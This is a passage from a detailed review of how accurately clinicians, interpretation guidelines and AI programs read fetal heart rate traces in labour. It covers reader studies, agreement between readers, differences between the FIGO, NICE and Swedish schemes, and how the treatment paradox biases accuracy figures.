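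Clinicians did better than two programs in *Cardiotocography-Based Experimental Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment*, a 2025 Japanese study. The 34 obstetricians and 22 midwives each received 50 traces from a single hospital to assess, 10 of them from affected babies. A baby counted as affected if its cord pH was below 7.1 or its Apgar score, a rating of its condition just after birth, was below 6. Results were available for 489 traces, 31 of them from affected babies. The clinicians and a deep-learning program each detected 7 of the 31, but the clinicians flagged only 8% of the healthy babies, while the program flagged 18%. A second program, which used measured features of the trace, detected one of the 31.

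The deep-learning program's area under the ROC curve was 0.52, close to guessing, compared with 0.69 for the readers. The team had earlier measured an area of 0.949 by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a program on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest. The team could not explain why the program did so much worse on new births from one hospital. The abstract states that help from deep learning improved sensitivity, but in the results table sensitivity fell from 22.6% to 12.9% or 9.7%, depending on how the team combined the readers' judgements with the program's.

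The studies that scored readers against the baby's outcome give these results:

| Study | Readers | Affected babies | Question | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | 35 of 140, encephalopathy | Is the trace abnormal? | 75% | 33% |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 10 | 35 of 140, encephalopathy | Would you act at once? | 41% | 13% |
| Ben M’Barek and colleagues, 2024 | 120 | 50 of 100, pH below 7.15 | Is the pH below 7.15? | about 53% | 37% |
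| Ben M’Barek and colleagues, 2026, unassisted | 211 | 50 of 100, pH below 7.15 | Is the pH below 7.15? | 49% | 41% |
| *Cardiotocography-Based Experimental Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment* | 56 | 31 of 489, pH below 7.1 or low Apgar score | Will the baby have asphyxia? | 23% | 8% |

Clinicians' sensitivity ranges from 23% to 75%. Differences in skill may explain little of this range, since the New Zealand readers alone had sensitivities of both 41% and 75%. A developer could make the same program look better or worse than clinicians by choosing which row to compare it with. The share of affected babies is also far higher in all these samples than on a ward, which may affect how readily readers raise an alarm.

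### Whether DeepCTG had already seen the test cases

The comparison between DeepCTG and the clinicians would be unfair if the developers had fitted the program to the traces used in the test. *DeepCTG® 1.0* (Ben M’Barek, Jauvion and colleagues, 2023) describes the program as a logistic regression, which multiplies each of several measurements by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. DeepCTG uses four measurements from the last 30 minutes of trace: the lowest and highest baseline, the total area of the accelerations and the total area of the decelerations.

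The developers had three collections of traces: 552 from CTU-UHB, a public Czech dataset; 675 from Beaujon hospital near Paris; and 300 from Lyon, Oxford and Brno, assembled for a research workshop. To test the program on one collection, they set its weights using the other two. In the published test on CTU-UHB, the program reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.74 with weights set without any traces from that dataset. CTU-UHB later supplied all 100 traces for the 2026 experiment.

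The separation was incomplete. The developers chose the four measurements from a list of 25 by comparing results on all three collections, including the Czech one. The workshop collection also contains 100 traces from Brno, the city where the CTU-UHB births took place. The 2026 paper describes the program as previously validated on CTU-UHB but does not specify which data were used to set the weights of the version shown to readers. If the developers refitted that version to all three collections, its training cases would have included the 100 test traces.

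Even then, the advantage would probably be small, because a program with only four measurements has little capacity to memorise individual cases. In the developers' cross-validation, the area under the curve was 0.780 on the traces used for fitting and 0.757 on the rest. Such overlap is unlikely to explain the gap between the success rates of unassisted readers (54%) and the program (about 70%).

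A more likely explanation is that DeepCTG suits the task because it can use patterns that would mislead clinicians who follow their training. In the developers' data, a larger area of accelerations went with a higher risk of acidaemia, although clinicians learn that accelerations are reassuring. The cause may be specific to the last half-hour of labour. For instance, monitors sometimes pick up the mother's heart rate by mistake, and it rises when she pushes.

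Badr Ben M'Barek and Grégoire Jauvion, who co-wrote the 2026 study, work for the company Genos Care and own shares in it. Jauvion also helped to develop DeepCTG. Both took part in the statistical analysis. The paper states that the company did not fund the study.

The 2023 paper compares DeepCTG with nine Czech obstetricians who had earlier predicted the outcome of the CTU-UHB births. Their majority vote detected about 45% of babies with a pH below 7.15 at a false-positive rate of about 25%. DeepCTG reached the same sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 12%. For this comparison, the developers trained it on the other two collections to predict the same outcome that the obstetricians were asked to predict.

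### How far readers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between readers with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means readers always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Two of the New Zealand readers show why correcting for chance matters. They gave the same answer about immediate action on 81% of the traces, but each recommended action on only about one trace in nine, so they would have agreed on about 80% by chance alone. Their kappa was 0.08, the lowest of any pair among the ten readers. The highest was 0.51.

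When Farquhar and colleagues showed the readers 30 of the traces again a year later, they gave the same opinion as before on whether a trace was abnormal in 63% to 93% of cases, depending on the reader. Excluding the four readers who agreed least with the others barely changed the sensitivity for an abnormal trace, but it lowered the sensitivity for immediate action from 41% to 36% and the false-positive rate from 13% to 7%.

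Such disagreement is typical. By January 2022, at least 49 studies had examined the consistency of CTG reading in labour, covering a total of 577 readers and 6,315 traces. Their results varied too widely to be summarised in a single figure. Readers agreed more with their own earlier readings than with other people's. They also agreed more on basic features, such as the baseline, than on the overall class of the trace. Rovas, Minkauskiene and colleagues (2025), in *Interobserver agreement*, likewise found higher agreement on single features than on overall class among six clinicians reading 84 traces.

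Agreement also depends on the guideline used. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, a 2025 review, cites a comparison in which kappa was 0.37 with FIGO's classification, 0.33 with NICE's and 0.15 with ACOG's. It also describes an Italian study in which obstetricians moved some traces from pathological to suspicious or normal once they knew the woman's history. Senior midwives changed their readings less. Doctors in a reader study that withholds the history may therefore raise more alarms than they would on the ward.

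More experienced readers do not reliably agree more with one another. In *Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation using the 2015 FIGO guidelines*, Neri, Ramirez Zegarra and colleagues (2025) had six midwives classify 100 traces recorded before operative deliveries. Overall kappa was 0.35, but it was 0.50 for normal traces and only 0.25 for suspicious ones, where a second opinion would be most useful. The three junior midwives agreed with one another much more than the three senior ones did (kappa 0.55 versus 0.18). Neri and colleagues suggest that the juniors followed the guideline more strictly, and point out that agreement does not show who was right.

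Some high kappas in this field measure agreement between groups rather than between individual clinicians. The 2024 website study reported a kappa of 0.63 between the majority verdicts of two professions. Taking a majority removes most personal differences before the comparison, so the figure is little guide to whether two colleagues on the same shift would agree.

A detection rate for "the clinician" is therefore the average of a particular group of people. In New Zealand, the reader who detected the most affected babies caught 91% of them but also flagged 47% of the healthy ones. Another caught 63% and flagged 35%. The group's average detection and false-positive rates may not match those of any one reader, and a program that outperforms the average may still do worse than some readers. Replacing a few readers could also change whether the program outperforms the average.

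### Programs scored against expert opinion

The studies in the table use the baby's condition to determine whether a reader was right, but other studies use expert judgement. In *Evaluating AI approaches for fetal heart rate interpretation*, published in 2026, GE HealthCare describes its test of its own program, which labels the baseline, accelerations, decelerations and contractions. Both the program and clinicians interpreted 800 traces from five American hospitals, and a panel of expert clinicians judged whether each interpretation was acceptable.

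The company decided in advance that the program would count as no worse than clinicians if its acceptance rate was within 15 percentage points of theirs. The program met this standard on four of the five main measures, with differences of 3.0 to 8.2 points, and failed on contraction duration. The margin was generous, because the panel accepted only 43.0% of the clinicians' own readings of contraction frequency and 69.2% of their baseline readings. GE HealthCare states that it did not examine clinical decisions or outcomes for mothers and babies.

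In an earlier paper from the company, *Development of a novel artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting fetal heart rate* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2025), experienced obstetric nurses labeled ten-minute traces, and two further clinicians checked each set of labels. Both checkers accepted the labels on only 591 of 4,200 traces, or 14%. The team used these 591 as its main test set, so it tested the program on the traces that experts found easiest to agree about. On a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, the program still scored only 0.52 for decelerations, compared with 0.80 for accelerations and 0.87 for contractions.

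A program that matches expert opinion could save staff time or make records more uniform. But when expert opinion is the standard for correct answers, a program is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the experts, even if it has recognised a danger they overlooked. A program that missed the asphyxiated baby that 14 of the 17 British experts also missed would have been marked correct. Such results therefore cannot show that a program detects more compromised babies than clinicians do.

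### The artificial setting

The main advantage of a reader study is that researchers control the conditions. They can show every reader the same traces and ask about concern and action separately. They can also conceal the outcome, since knowing it affects judgement. Farquhar and colleagues cite an experiment in which 123 health professionals read 42 traces and judged them more pessimistically after learning the babies' outcomes. The Oxford delivery records lack the safeguard of a concealed outcome.

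When clinicians re-read recorded traces, no patient's care depends on their answers, and the studies do not show whether this makes them raise more alarms or fewer. They also cannot treat the likely cause and see whether the fetal heart rate recovers. But they have no other patients to attend to and can take as long as they like, so a reader study may overstate how much a tired midwife would notice on a night shift.

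Reader studies are therefore better evidence than delivery records of what clinicians can recognise in a trace, but weaker evidence of what they do during a real labour. A direct measurement would require staff to record how worried they were at set times during labour, before anyone knew the outcome, and none of these studies collected that information.

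## The accuracy of interpretation guidelines as a stand-in for clinicians

Researchers can also derive a detection rate for clinicians from a guideline, without asking anyone to judge the baby's condition. Readers record the features of a stored trace, such as its baseline and decelerations, and the researchers then apply the guideline's written rules to those features. A compromised baby counts as detected if the rules put its trace in the most serious class. The resulting sensitivities range from under 15% to over 90%, depending on the guideline and on how the researchers treat the middle class.

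### How the schemes sort a trace

The main schemes all have three classes but set different limits. Under FIGO's 2015 guideline, which Ayres-de-Campos (2015) set out with colleagues, a trace is normal if its baseline and variability are within the usual ranges and no decelerations recur with more than half of the contractions. It is pathological if any of these is present:

- a baseline below 100 beats a minute
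- variability that stays too low for more than 50 minutes or too high for more than 30, or a smooth, wave-like (sinusoidal) pattern
- late or prolonged decelerations that recur for more than 30 minutes, or 20 if variability is also reduced
- a single deceleration of more than 5 minutes

Everything else is suspicious.

NICE uses the same three category names as FIGO but has lower thresholds for several features. Either a baseline above 160 beats per minute or a single deceleration of 3 minutes is enough to make a trace pathological. A trace with a steady baseline of 170 and no other abnormality is therefore pathological under NICE's guideline but only suspicious under FIGO's.

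The American scheme, which ACOG uses, came from a 2008 workshop of the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). Its Category III is narrow, covering only sinusoidal traces and those that combine absent variability with a slow baseline or with recurrent late or variable decelerations. As a result, up to 85% of traces in daily practice can fall into Category II, according to Varisco and colleagues.

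Sweden had its own template, SWE-09, from 2009 and replaced it with SWE-17, an adaptation of FIGO's 2015 rules. Ekengård (2023) points out in *Classification of Cardiotocographic Patterns During Labor* that FIGO issued those rules without evaluating them first.

Clinicians using different guidelines classify the same traces differently. In *Agreement and accuracy using the FIGO, ACOG and NICE cardiotocography interpretation guidelines*, Santo, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues had 27 clinicians classify the same 151 traces, each using their own hospital's guideline. The Boston group, using ACOG's guideline, put 81% of traces in the middle class, compared with 52% for the Lisbon group, using FIGO's 1987 guideline, and 33% for the London group, using NICE's 2007 guideline. Clinicians put the traces of acidaemic babies in the most serious class 32% of the time in Boston, 89% in Lisbon and 97% in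 London. Only seven babies were acidaemic, so these sensitivities are rough, and local training may explain part of the gap.

### What the middle class does to the error rates

*Low sensitivity of the new FIGO classification system for electronic fetal monitoring* (Ekengård, Cardell and Herbst, 2020), a Swedish study of the second stage of labour, gives the counts needed to see how much accuracy depends on the middle category. It included 295 babies with a cord pH below 7.05 and 591 healthy controls, most of whom were the next two eligible babies born at the same hospital after each case. Three readers from a group of 21 midwives, trainees and obstetricians assessed each trace. They knew only that the woman had carried one baby and had given birth vaginally or by caesarean in the second stage.

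The readers described the features, and one of the researchers converted each description into a class by following the template strictly. The majority class of the three readers was final, with an experienced obstetrician as a fourth reader if all three differed. FIGO's 2015 rules sorted the traces as follows:

| FIGO class | Acidaemic babies | Healthy babies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 10 | 133 |
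| Suspicious | 137 | 384 |
| Pathological | 148 | 74 |
| Total | 295 | 591 |

If only a pathological trace counts as a flag, sensitivity is 50.2% (148 of 295) and the false-positive rate is 12.5% (74 of 591). If a suspicious trace also counts, the same traces, readers and rules give a sensitivity of 96.6% (285 of 295) and a false-positive rate of 77.5% (458 of 591).

SWE-17 classed far more healthy babies as normal than FIGO did (400 against 133). It also classed 49 of the acidaemic babies as normal. Ekengård and colleagues could not explain this, although they note that the template defines decelerations differently. They judged SWE-17 the best compromise, provided that staff also act on suspicious traces. However, the same three researchers found in *Impaired validity of the new FIGO and Swedish CTG classification templates* (2022) that the older SWE-09 separated the two groups best in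 the first stage of labour.

### A new template built from 1,092 births

Fogelberg, Wagner Bjurström and colleagues (2026), in *An attempt to improve recognition of fetal acidemia*, tried to write better rules. They compared 364 acidaemic babies with 728 controls from three labour units in one region of Sweden. For each pattern in the trace they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of acidaemia with and without the pattern. Patterns with an odds ratio of about 5 or more became criteria for a pathological trace, along with some rare patterns that clinicians accept as dangerous. Model 1 flags a trace that meets any one criterion, and Model 2 also flags a trace that has two weaker signs.

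The most useful criterion, which was new, was whether decelerations kept the heart rate below its baseline for at least half of a 30-minute period. This happened in 62% of the acidaemic babies and 11% of the controls, so this criterion alone detected more acidaemic babies than all of FIGO's pathological criteria combined.

The table gives sensitivity first and the false-positive rate second.

| Study and scheme | Pathological only | Pathological or suspicious |
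|---|---:|---:|
| Ekengård and colleagues, FIGO 2015 | 50.2% / 12.5% | 96.6% / 77.5% |
| Ekengård and colleagues, SWE-17 | 62.0% / 15.2% | 83.4% / 32.3% |
| Ekengård and colleagues, SWE-09 | 87.1% / 44.5% | 97.6% / 71.7% |
| Fogelberg and colleagues, FIGO 2015 | 50.8% / 7.4% | 92.9% / 63.7% |
| Fogelberg and colleagues, SWE-17 | 57.1% / 8.8% | 73.4% / 18.5% |
| Fogelberg and colleagues, NICE 2022 | 87.4% / 29.4% | 96.1% / 62.5% |
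| Fogelberg and colleagues, Model 1 | 86.3% / 22.1% | no middle class |
| Fogelberg and colleagues, Model 2 | 86.5% / 23.6% | no middle class |

(The 18.5% for SWE-17 comes from the paper's discussion. The results section gives a specificity identical to the sensitivity, evidently a copying error.)

Model 1 matches NICE's sensitivity with fewer false alarms, but Fogelberg and colleagues chose its criteria and tested them on the same births, which biases the result in its favour. They call the findings hypothesis-generating and plan to test the template on new traces. Their study is also not an independent second measurement of FIGO and SWE-17, because some of its births appear in the 2020 study. Despite this overlap, FIGO's false-positive rate fell from 12.5% in the 2020 study to 7.4% in the later one. The later sample included caesareans from the first stage of labour, and members of the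 research team read the traces instead of ward staff. Fixed rules still give different error rates when the readers and the mix of births change.

### The 7.4% predictive value and its source

Both Swedish studies were designed so that a third of the babies were acidaemic, so neither can show how often a pathological trace correctly indicates acidaemia on an ordinary ward. Çetinkaya Demir and Orhaner (2026), in *Association of Intrapartum Cardiotocography Findings with Umbilical Arterial Blood Gas Parameters*, report a positive predictive value of 7.4% for 596 women at a Turkish teaching hospital. Of the 162 babies with worrying traces, 12 had a cord pH below 7.20. Sensitivity was 42.9% (12 of 28) and the false-positive rate was 26.4%.

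Every woman in the "positive" group had both a Category II or III trace and a caesarean for suspected fetal distress, while the comparison group had Category I traces throughout. Category II is so common that many women must have had such a trace and given birth without an operation for distress, yet the analysis includes none of them. The 7.4% therefore reflects the obstetricians' decisions to operate as well as the NICHD classification, much as the Oxford delivery records do, and is not a test of the scheme itself. Some of the caesareans may also have prevented acidaemia. With only 28 acidaemic babies, the data are also compatible with no link between group and low pH.

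Çetinkaya Demir and Orhaner describe their result as consistent with *Performance of five cardiotocography classification templates in labor* (Kling, Rehnström and Herbst, 2024), which compared five templates on the last hour of trace from births in Lund over four months. Of 573 babies, 38 had a pH below 7.10.

| Template | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| NICE 2022 | 92% | 37% |
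| SWE-09 | 92% | 38% |
| NICE 2017 | 68% | 22% |
| FIGO 2015 | 42% | 10% |
| SWE-17 | 39% | 9% |

The Lund study supports the point that no scheme combines high sensitivity with few false alarms, but not the figure of 7.4%. Its predictive values ranged from 15% for NICE 2022 and SWE-09 to 24% for FIGO, two to three times as high, even though the study used a stricter definition of acidaemia, which should have lowered them. This is partly because 6.6% of the Lund babies had a pH below 7.10, more than the 1 to 3% usually reported. At a prevalence of 2%, the same error rates would give predictive values of about 5% for NICE 2022 and 8% for FIGO.

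The two NICE rows also show how unstable this human benchmark is. On the same traces, the 2022 edition's sensitivity for acidaemia was 24 percentage points higher than the 2017 edition's, with no change in clinicians' skill. For the 2022 edition, NICE had reviewed only the evidence on fetal blood sampling. NICE then changed the rule on late decelerations in November 2025, so the published accuracy of "NICE 2022" applies to a superseded version. Sweden, by contrast, replaced SWE-09 with SWE-17, which in Lund detected fewer than half as many acidaemic babies and raised about a quarter as many false alarms.

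Nearly all of this evidence comes from one research group. Andreas Herbst co-wrote all four Swedish comparisons and helped develop both Swedish templates. Studies from elsewhere are hard to combine with these comparisons. In *A systematic catalog of studies on fetal heart rate pattern*, Goos, Dankelman and colleagues (2024) found 42 studies that differed in the guideline used, the timing and length of the trace, and the number of assessors.

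### Whether a guideline can represent staff

A guideline is an attractive benchmark because anyone can apply the same written rules to a new collection of traces, and the result does not depend on whether staff had time to operate or which reason they entered on a form. Hospitals also teach guidelines, and Fogelberg and colleagues report from their earlier work that registrars (doctors training as specialists) rely largely on the current one when they screen traces. The class a guideline assigns to a trace may be close to the actual judgement of an inexperienced doctor on a night shift.

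The reproducibility is partial, though, because people still have to identify the features. In the 2020 Swedish study, the three readers' descriptions led to the same FIGO class for only about half of the traces.

A larger difficulty is that a trace's class does not by itself determine what staff should do. If a trace is suspicious and nothing else is wrong, NICE tells staff to assess the woman fully and treat any likely cause. If labour is also slow, or there is sepsis or meconium, they should get an urgent senior review and consider stimulating the baby's scalp or speeding up the birth. Staff can therefore follow the guideline and still give quite different care to two women with identical traces.

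Under NICE's guideline, clinicians respond even to a pathological trace by first getting a senior review and treating the cause, and they consider a faster birth if the trace does not improve. The guideline's false-positive rate of 29% in the 2026 study is therefore a rate of unnecessary reviews. Comparing it with the false-positive rate of a program whose alarm means "deliver now" would be misleading.

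A guideline's accuracy cannot measure how well clinicians choose which suspicious traces to act on, and under FIGO's rules 59% of the traces were suspicious. By the FIGO counts from 2020, staff who acted on every pathological trace and a random quarter of the suspicious ones would detect about 62% of the acidaemic babies, with a false-positive rate of 29%. If they used the woman's history and the progress of labour to choose that quarter well, they would detect more of these babies with the same number of false alarms.

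The choice of guideline to represent clinicians can also determine whether a machine-learning program appears to outperform them. Fogelberg and colleagues cite a program from McCoy and La Cava that had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 76% for a pH below 7.05. Its sensitivity is far higher than FIGO's 51% but lower than NICE's 87%. The births were different, so these comparisons illustrate the problem but are not sound.

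### The case for "physiological" interpretation

Some clinicians argue that three-class schemes are the wrong standard. The best-known is Edwin Chandraharan, an obstetrician who served on the panel for FIGO's 2015 guideline. Advocates of "physiological" interpretation regard decelerations as reflexes that protect the baby's heart. They ask what kind of oxygen shortage a trace suggests (chronic, gradually evolving, subacute or acute) and whether the baby is still compensating for it. A baby that has decelerations but keeps a stable baseline and normal variability is probably coping. The approach is used in the National Health Service, where the flow charts in Milton Keynes University Hospital's *Fetal monitoring guideline* follow these types of oxygen shortage. The accuracy of NICE's classes is weak evidence of how staff who work this way read a trace.

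Gillon, Velemir and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement between an Expert in Physiological Interpretation of Cardiotocographs (CTG)*, call the conventional guidelines illogical and state that hospitals that adopted the physiological approach roughly halved both encephalopathy and emergency caesareans. But the timing of these falls does not show that the approach caused them. It began in 2006 at a London hospital where, by the paper's account, lack of knowledge and training had contributed to 13 of 14 cases of severe encephalopathy. Intensive training might have helped there whichever method of interpretation was taught.

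The paper also misreports Nelson's 1996 figure of 99.8% as the share of babies with repeated late decelerations and reduced variability who had a normal cord pH. The figure refers to cerebral palsy, which is much rarer than acidaemia.

A comparison by Zamora Del Pozo and colleagues, summarised by Fogelberg and colleagues, provides stronger support. Chandraharan's guideline had a sensitivity of 79% for a pH below 7.10, against 39% for NICE 2017, 24% for FIGO and 15% for the American Category III. However, the summary gives no false-positive rates, and SWE-09 shows that a scheme can reach a high sensitivity by flagging a large share of healthy babies. The gain in agreement between experts looks small. *Is the fetus fit for labor?* (Pereira, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which Chandraharan co-authored, reports a kappa of 0.57 for decisions to intervene with a physiological decision tree and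 0.53 with FIGO's classification.

The argument also has a commercial side. Gillon and colleagues (2025) tested Tweris Mini, a phone app that classifies photographs of traces by physiological type. It gave the same classification as an expert on 94 of 100 traces and nearly always recommended the same management. The expert, Chandraharan, is a co-founder of the Tweris project, as are two of his co-authors, one of whom operated the app in the test. The app is free for now. The three founders also co-wrote an earlier agreement study, *Physiological interpretation of cardiotocograph (CTG)* (Chandraharan, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 study did not check the app's or Chandraharan's classifications against the babies' condition at birth, so the 94% measures only how closely the app agrees with one advocate of the method.

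## Interventions that change the outcome they are judged by

Researchers judge warnings by the baby's condition at birth, whether they use delivery records, reader studies or guideline scores. That condition depends partly on what staff did after seeing the trace. Suppose a midwife notices late decelerations and falling variability, an obstetrician performs a caesarean half an hour later, and the cord blood is normal. If the baby would otherwise have become acidaemic, the warning was correct and the operation worked, yet an accuracy study counts the warning as a false positive.

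Researchers call this distortion the treatment paradox. Cheong-See, Allotey and colleagues convened a panel of 24 specialists to look for solutions for their paper *Prediction models in obstetrics* (2016). *The treatment paradox*, an online guide from a research project on birth outcomes, quotes their example of a model for predicting complications of pre-eclampsia in which high blood pressure did not emerge as a predictor. The likely reason is that women with high blood pressure received drugs or an early delivery, so fewer of them developed complications.

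### How a correct warning becomes a false alarm

The distortion occurs when four things are true of the same birth:

1. Without treatment, the baby would have been born compromised.
2. The warning led staff to treat the mother or deliver the baby.
3. The treatment prevented the compromise.
4. The study classifies the baby by its actual outcome, not by the outcome it would have had without treatment.

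If clinicians respond to a warning and their treatment prevents harm, the baby is counted as unaffected instead of compromised, and the clinicians lose a detection and gain a false alarm. If the baby would have been well without treatment, "false positive" is the right label. If the treatment comes too late, the baby is born compromised and the warning counts as a detection, so an obstetrician who operates too late scores better than one who operates in time.

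Large datasets contain signs of this effect. *Obstetric studies identifying risk factors with treatment paradox*, from the same project, describes an American model by Leith and colleagues, based on 836,216 births, 376 of which were followed by encephalopathy from oxygen shortage. An awkward position of the baby and weak contractions both appeared to protect against brain injury. Leith and colleagues suggested that such conditions made staff more alert, so they treated sooner.

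Comparing clinicians and programs on stored traces underestimates the clinicians' detection rate more than the programs'. When a clinician correctly identifies a baby at risk and acts on it, the baby may be born healthy, and the warning is then not counted as a detection. The program's alarms never reached the ward, so its correct alarms are lost this way only if staff happened to treat the same baby. The babies recorded as compromised are those whose treatment was absent, late or ineffective, so the sample over-represents the clinicians' failures.

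### Normal cord blood as evidence of an unnecessary operation

Georgieva and colleagues, who cited Cheong-See's paper in 2017, gave another reason for calling an operation unnecessary when the baby had no acidaemia. They argued that if an operation had averted something worse, the baby could still show some acidaemia and would fall into the moderate or mild group.

This reasoning depends on staff usually stepping in after the blood has begun to turn acidic. That may often be true of forceps deliveries late in the second stage, but not of every operation. In an invented example, a baby's pH falls steadily from 7.25 to 7.00 over an hour. A birth after 48 minutes gives moderate acidaemia, and one between 24 and 48 minutes gives mild acidaemia. A birth in the first 24 minutes gives a pH of 7.15 or more, which the study classes as normal, so the fastest response counts as a false alarm even though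 the danger was the same.

The argument also affects sensitivity. Staff carried out 719 distress deliveries of babies with mild acidaemia, which count neither as detections in the 32.6% sensitivity for severe and moderate compromise nor as false alarms. If some of these deliveries prevented severe or moderate compromise, they should count as detections. If 10% did, the clinicians' sensitivity would be 38.2%, slightly above the 37.8% published for OxSys. OxSys would regain its lead if it had also alarmed for more than 43% of the babies in that 10%.

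### Correcting the 2017 counts

The normal group matters more because it includes 3,068 distress deliveries. Let f be the share of these that averted severe or moderate compromise. Each such baby belongs among the compromised and among the clinicians' detections, which gives:

Sensitivity = (261 + 3,068f) / (800 + 3,068f)

False-positive rate = 3,068(1 − f) / (18,793 − 3,068f)

OxSys flagged 302 of the original 800 compromised babies, 41 more than the clinicians did. It keeps its lead in sensitivity only if it missed fewer than 41 of the 3,068f rescued babies, so it must have flagged a proportion greater than 1 − 41/(3,068f) of them.

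| Assumed f | Babies rescued | Clinicians' sensitivity | Clinicians' false-positive rate | Share of rescued babies OxSys must have flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 32.6% | 16.3% | none |
| 1% | 31 | 35.1% | 16.2% | none |
| 2% | 61 | 37.4% | 16.1% | 33% |
| 5% | 153 | 43.5% | 15.6% | 73% |
| 10% | 307 | 51.3% | 14.9% | 87% |

OxSys has the higher detection rate when f is below about 1.3%, even if it flagged none of the rescued babies. If it flagged them as often as it flagged the other compromised babies (38%), the clinicians have the higher rate once f passes about 2.1%, or 66 babies. OxSys's advantage in false alarms is much less sensitive to f because it is a difference of 358 babies, and it holds at every value in the table.

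The values of f are illustrative. The old trials comparing CTG with intermittent listening give only a sense of scale. By the Cochrane reviewers' figures, continuous monitoring prevented roughly one seizure for every 26 extra operations (15 caesareans and about 11 forceps or vacuum births). This ratio is not an estimate of f, since seizures are only one form of harm and something other than the operations may have prevented them, but it makes a value of a few per cent plausible.

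A proper test also needs a count of how many of the 3,068 babies triggered an OxSys alarm. The 2017 paper gives separate totals for distress deliveries and alarms, but not the number of deliveries with both. Even that count would somewhat underrate OxSys, because an early caesarean cuts the trace short and may prevent an alarm that would have come later in labour.

The correction is also one-sided because it counts only babies whom the clinicians flagged. Staff may also have averted compromise by stopping oxytocin, or by performing a caesarean that was recorded as being for slow progress. An OxSys alarm in such a labour would be correct, but the study counts it as false. Suppose f is 5% and OxSys flagged 38% of the rescued babies. The clinicians would then have about 55 more detections than OxSys, and 55 correct alarms of this kind among the 15,725 normal births without a distress delivery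 would eliminate the difference.

The treatment paradox is less able to explain the 2019 gap between the network's 53% sensitivity and the clinicians' 31%. If the clinicians' false-positive rate in that test set was 15%, there were about 637 distress deliveries among the 4,249 normal births. If 5% of those deliveries prevented acidaemia, the clinicians' sensitivity would rise to about 41%, and the network would still be ahead even if it had flagged none of the rescued babies. At 10%, the clinicians' sensitivity would be 49%, and the network would still be ahead if it had flagged at least 39% of the rescued babies, a lower share than the 53% it detected among the others. The treatment paradox could therefore explain all of OxSys's lead in 2017, but it could explain all of the network's lead only if operations prevented acidaemia fairly often.

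Interventions can bias predictive values just as much. In the Turkish study by Çetinkaya Demir and Orhaner, 7.4% of the warnings were counted as correct, and 150 caesareans were counted as false alarms. If 10% of those caesareans prevented acidaemia, 17% of the warnings were correct.

### Programs trained on treated births

A network learns from labels, and a baby whom staff rescued is labelled "healthy". Suppose two patterns each appear in 100 labours. Without treatment, pattern A would lead to compromise in 20 of them, but staff know it well and prevent 15 cases, so only 5 babies are labelled "compromised". Pattern B would lead to compromise in 10, and staff overlook it, so all 10 babies are labelled "compromised". A network trained on these births would rate B as twice as dangerous as A, although without treatment A is twice as dangerous as B.

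Developers often give more weight to errors on compromised babies during training, as the Oxford group did. This raises the scores of both patterns but leaves B above A. Testing the network on births held back from training does not reveal the mistake either, because the same staff treated those babies, so the labels have the same bias.

Such a network estimates the risk that remains after the usual treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this risk "under current care" and warn against using it to decide who needs less treatment. They cite a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, which its developers hoped would identify patients who could safely stay at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given them intensive care. Sending them home because of that rating would have denied them the care that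 had lowered their risk.

In labour, the danger depends on how staff use the network. A network that responds mainly to pattern B could be valuable as an extra alarm, since it would flag babies whom staff tend to miss. But if staff saw pattern A and waited because the score was low, they would withhold the treatment that had made the pattern look safe.

Asfaw and colleagues, who trained their network on more than 43,000 Oxford births without severe compromise, acknowledged that "the false positive rate cannot be precisely defined" in routine data with so much intervention. Sensitivity cannot be precisely defined either, because the number of babies who would have been compromised without treatment is unknown.

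Once a program is in use, its measured accuracy becomes even harder to interpret. If its alarms lead to timely deliveries, the babies do well and the alarms look false. Measured accuracy can also improve while patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that treats all its cancer patients, then starts using a model to decide which of them to spare the side effects. Because of the model, the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, the only ones the therapy helps. Their outcomes worsen and differ more from those of the other patients, so the model's area under the ROC curve rises.

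### Leaving out treated births

The simplest remedy is to study only births in which staff did not intervene. Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues came close to this in *Time-Dependent Association Between Cardiotocographic Features and Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy* (2025), where they excluded caesareans from a Californian dataset and analysed 25,197 vaginal births. They excluded caesareans because they were studying how the trace changes as birth approaches, and in a caesarean the clinician sets the time of birth. Ben M'Barek and colleagues also left caesareans out of their 2026 reader study, because they did not know how long after the end of the trace the baby was born.

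Requiring a good signal can also exclude caesareans as a side effect. In *Predicting Fetal Acidemia Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Breda, Joshi and colleagues (2026) required a good heart rate signal in the 30 minutes before birth, which restricted their data to vaginal births.

Excluding caesareans leaves forceps and vacuum births in the data, and these made up about 70% of the distress deliveries in Oxford's normal group. Excluding all operative births leaves only untreated patients, who, as van Geloven and colleagues point out, do not represent patients whose treatment is still undecided. Babies born without intervention mostly had reassuring traces, so a program trained on them has few examples of the labours in which staff most need advice. The delivery-record benchmark cannot exclude all operative births, because distress deliveries are the clinicians' only detections. Without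 them, the 2017 study would have 539 compromised babies and a sensitivity of zero.

Cheong-See's panel also considered the opposite approach of counting the treatment itself as a bad outcome. If every distress delivery in the 2017 study counted as a case of compromise, the clinicians' sensitivity would be 88% and their false-positive rate zero, because they would always be right by definition.

### Estimating the outcome without treatment

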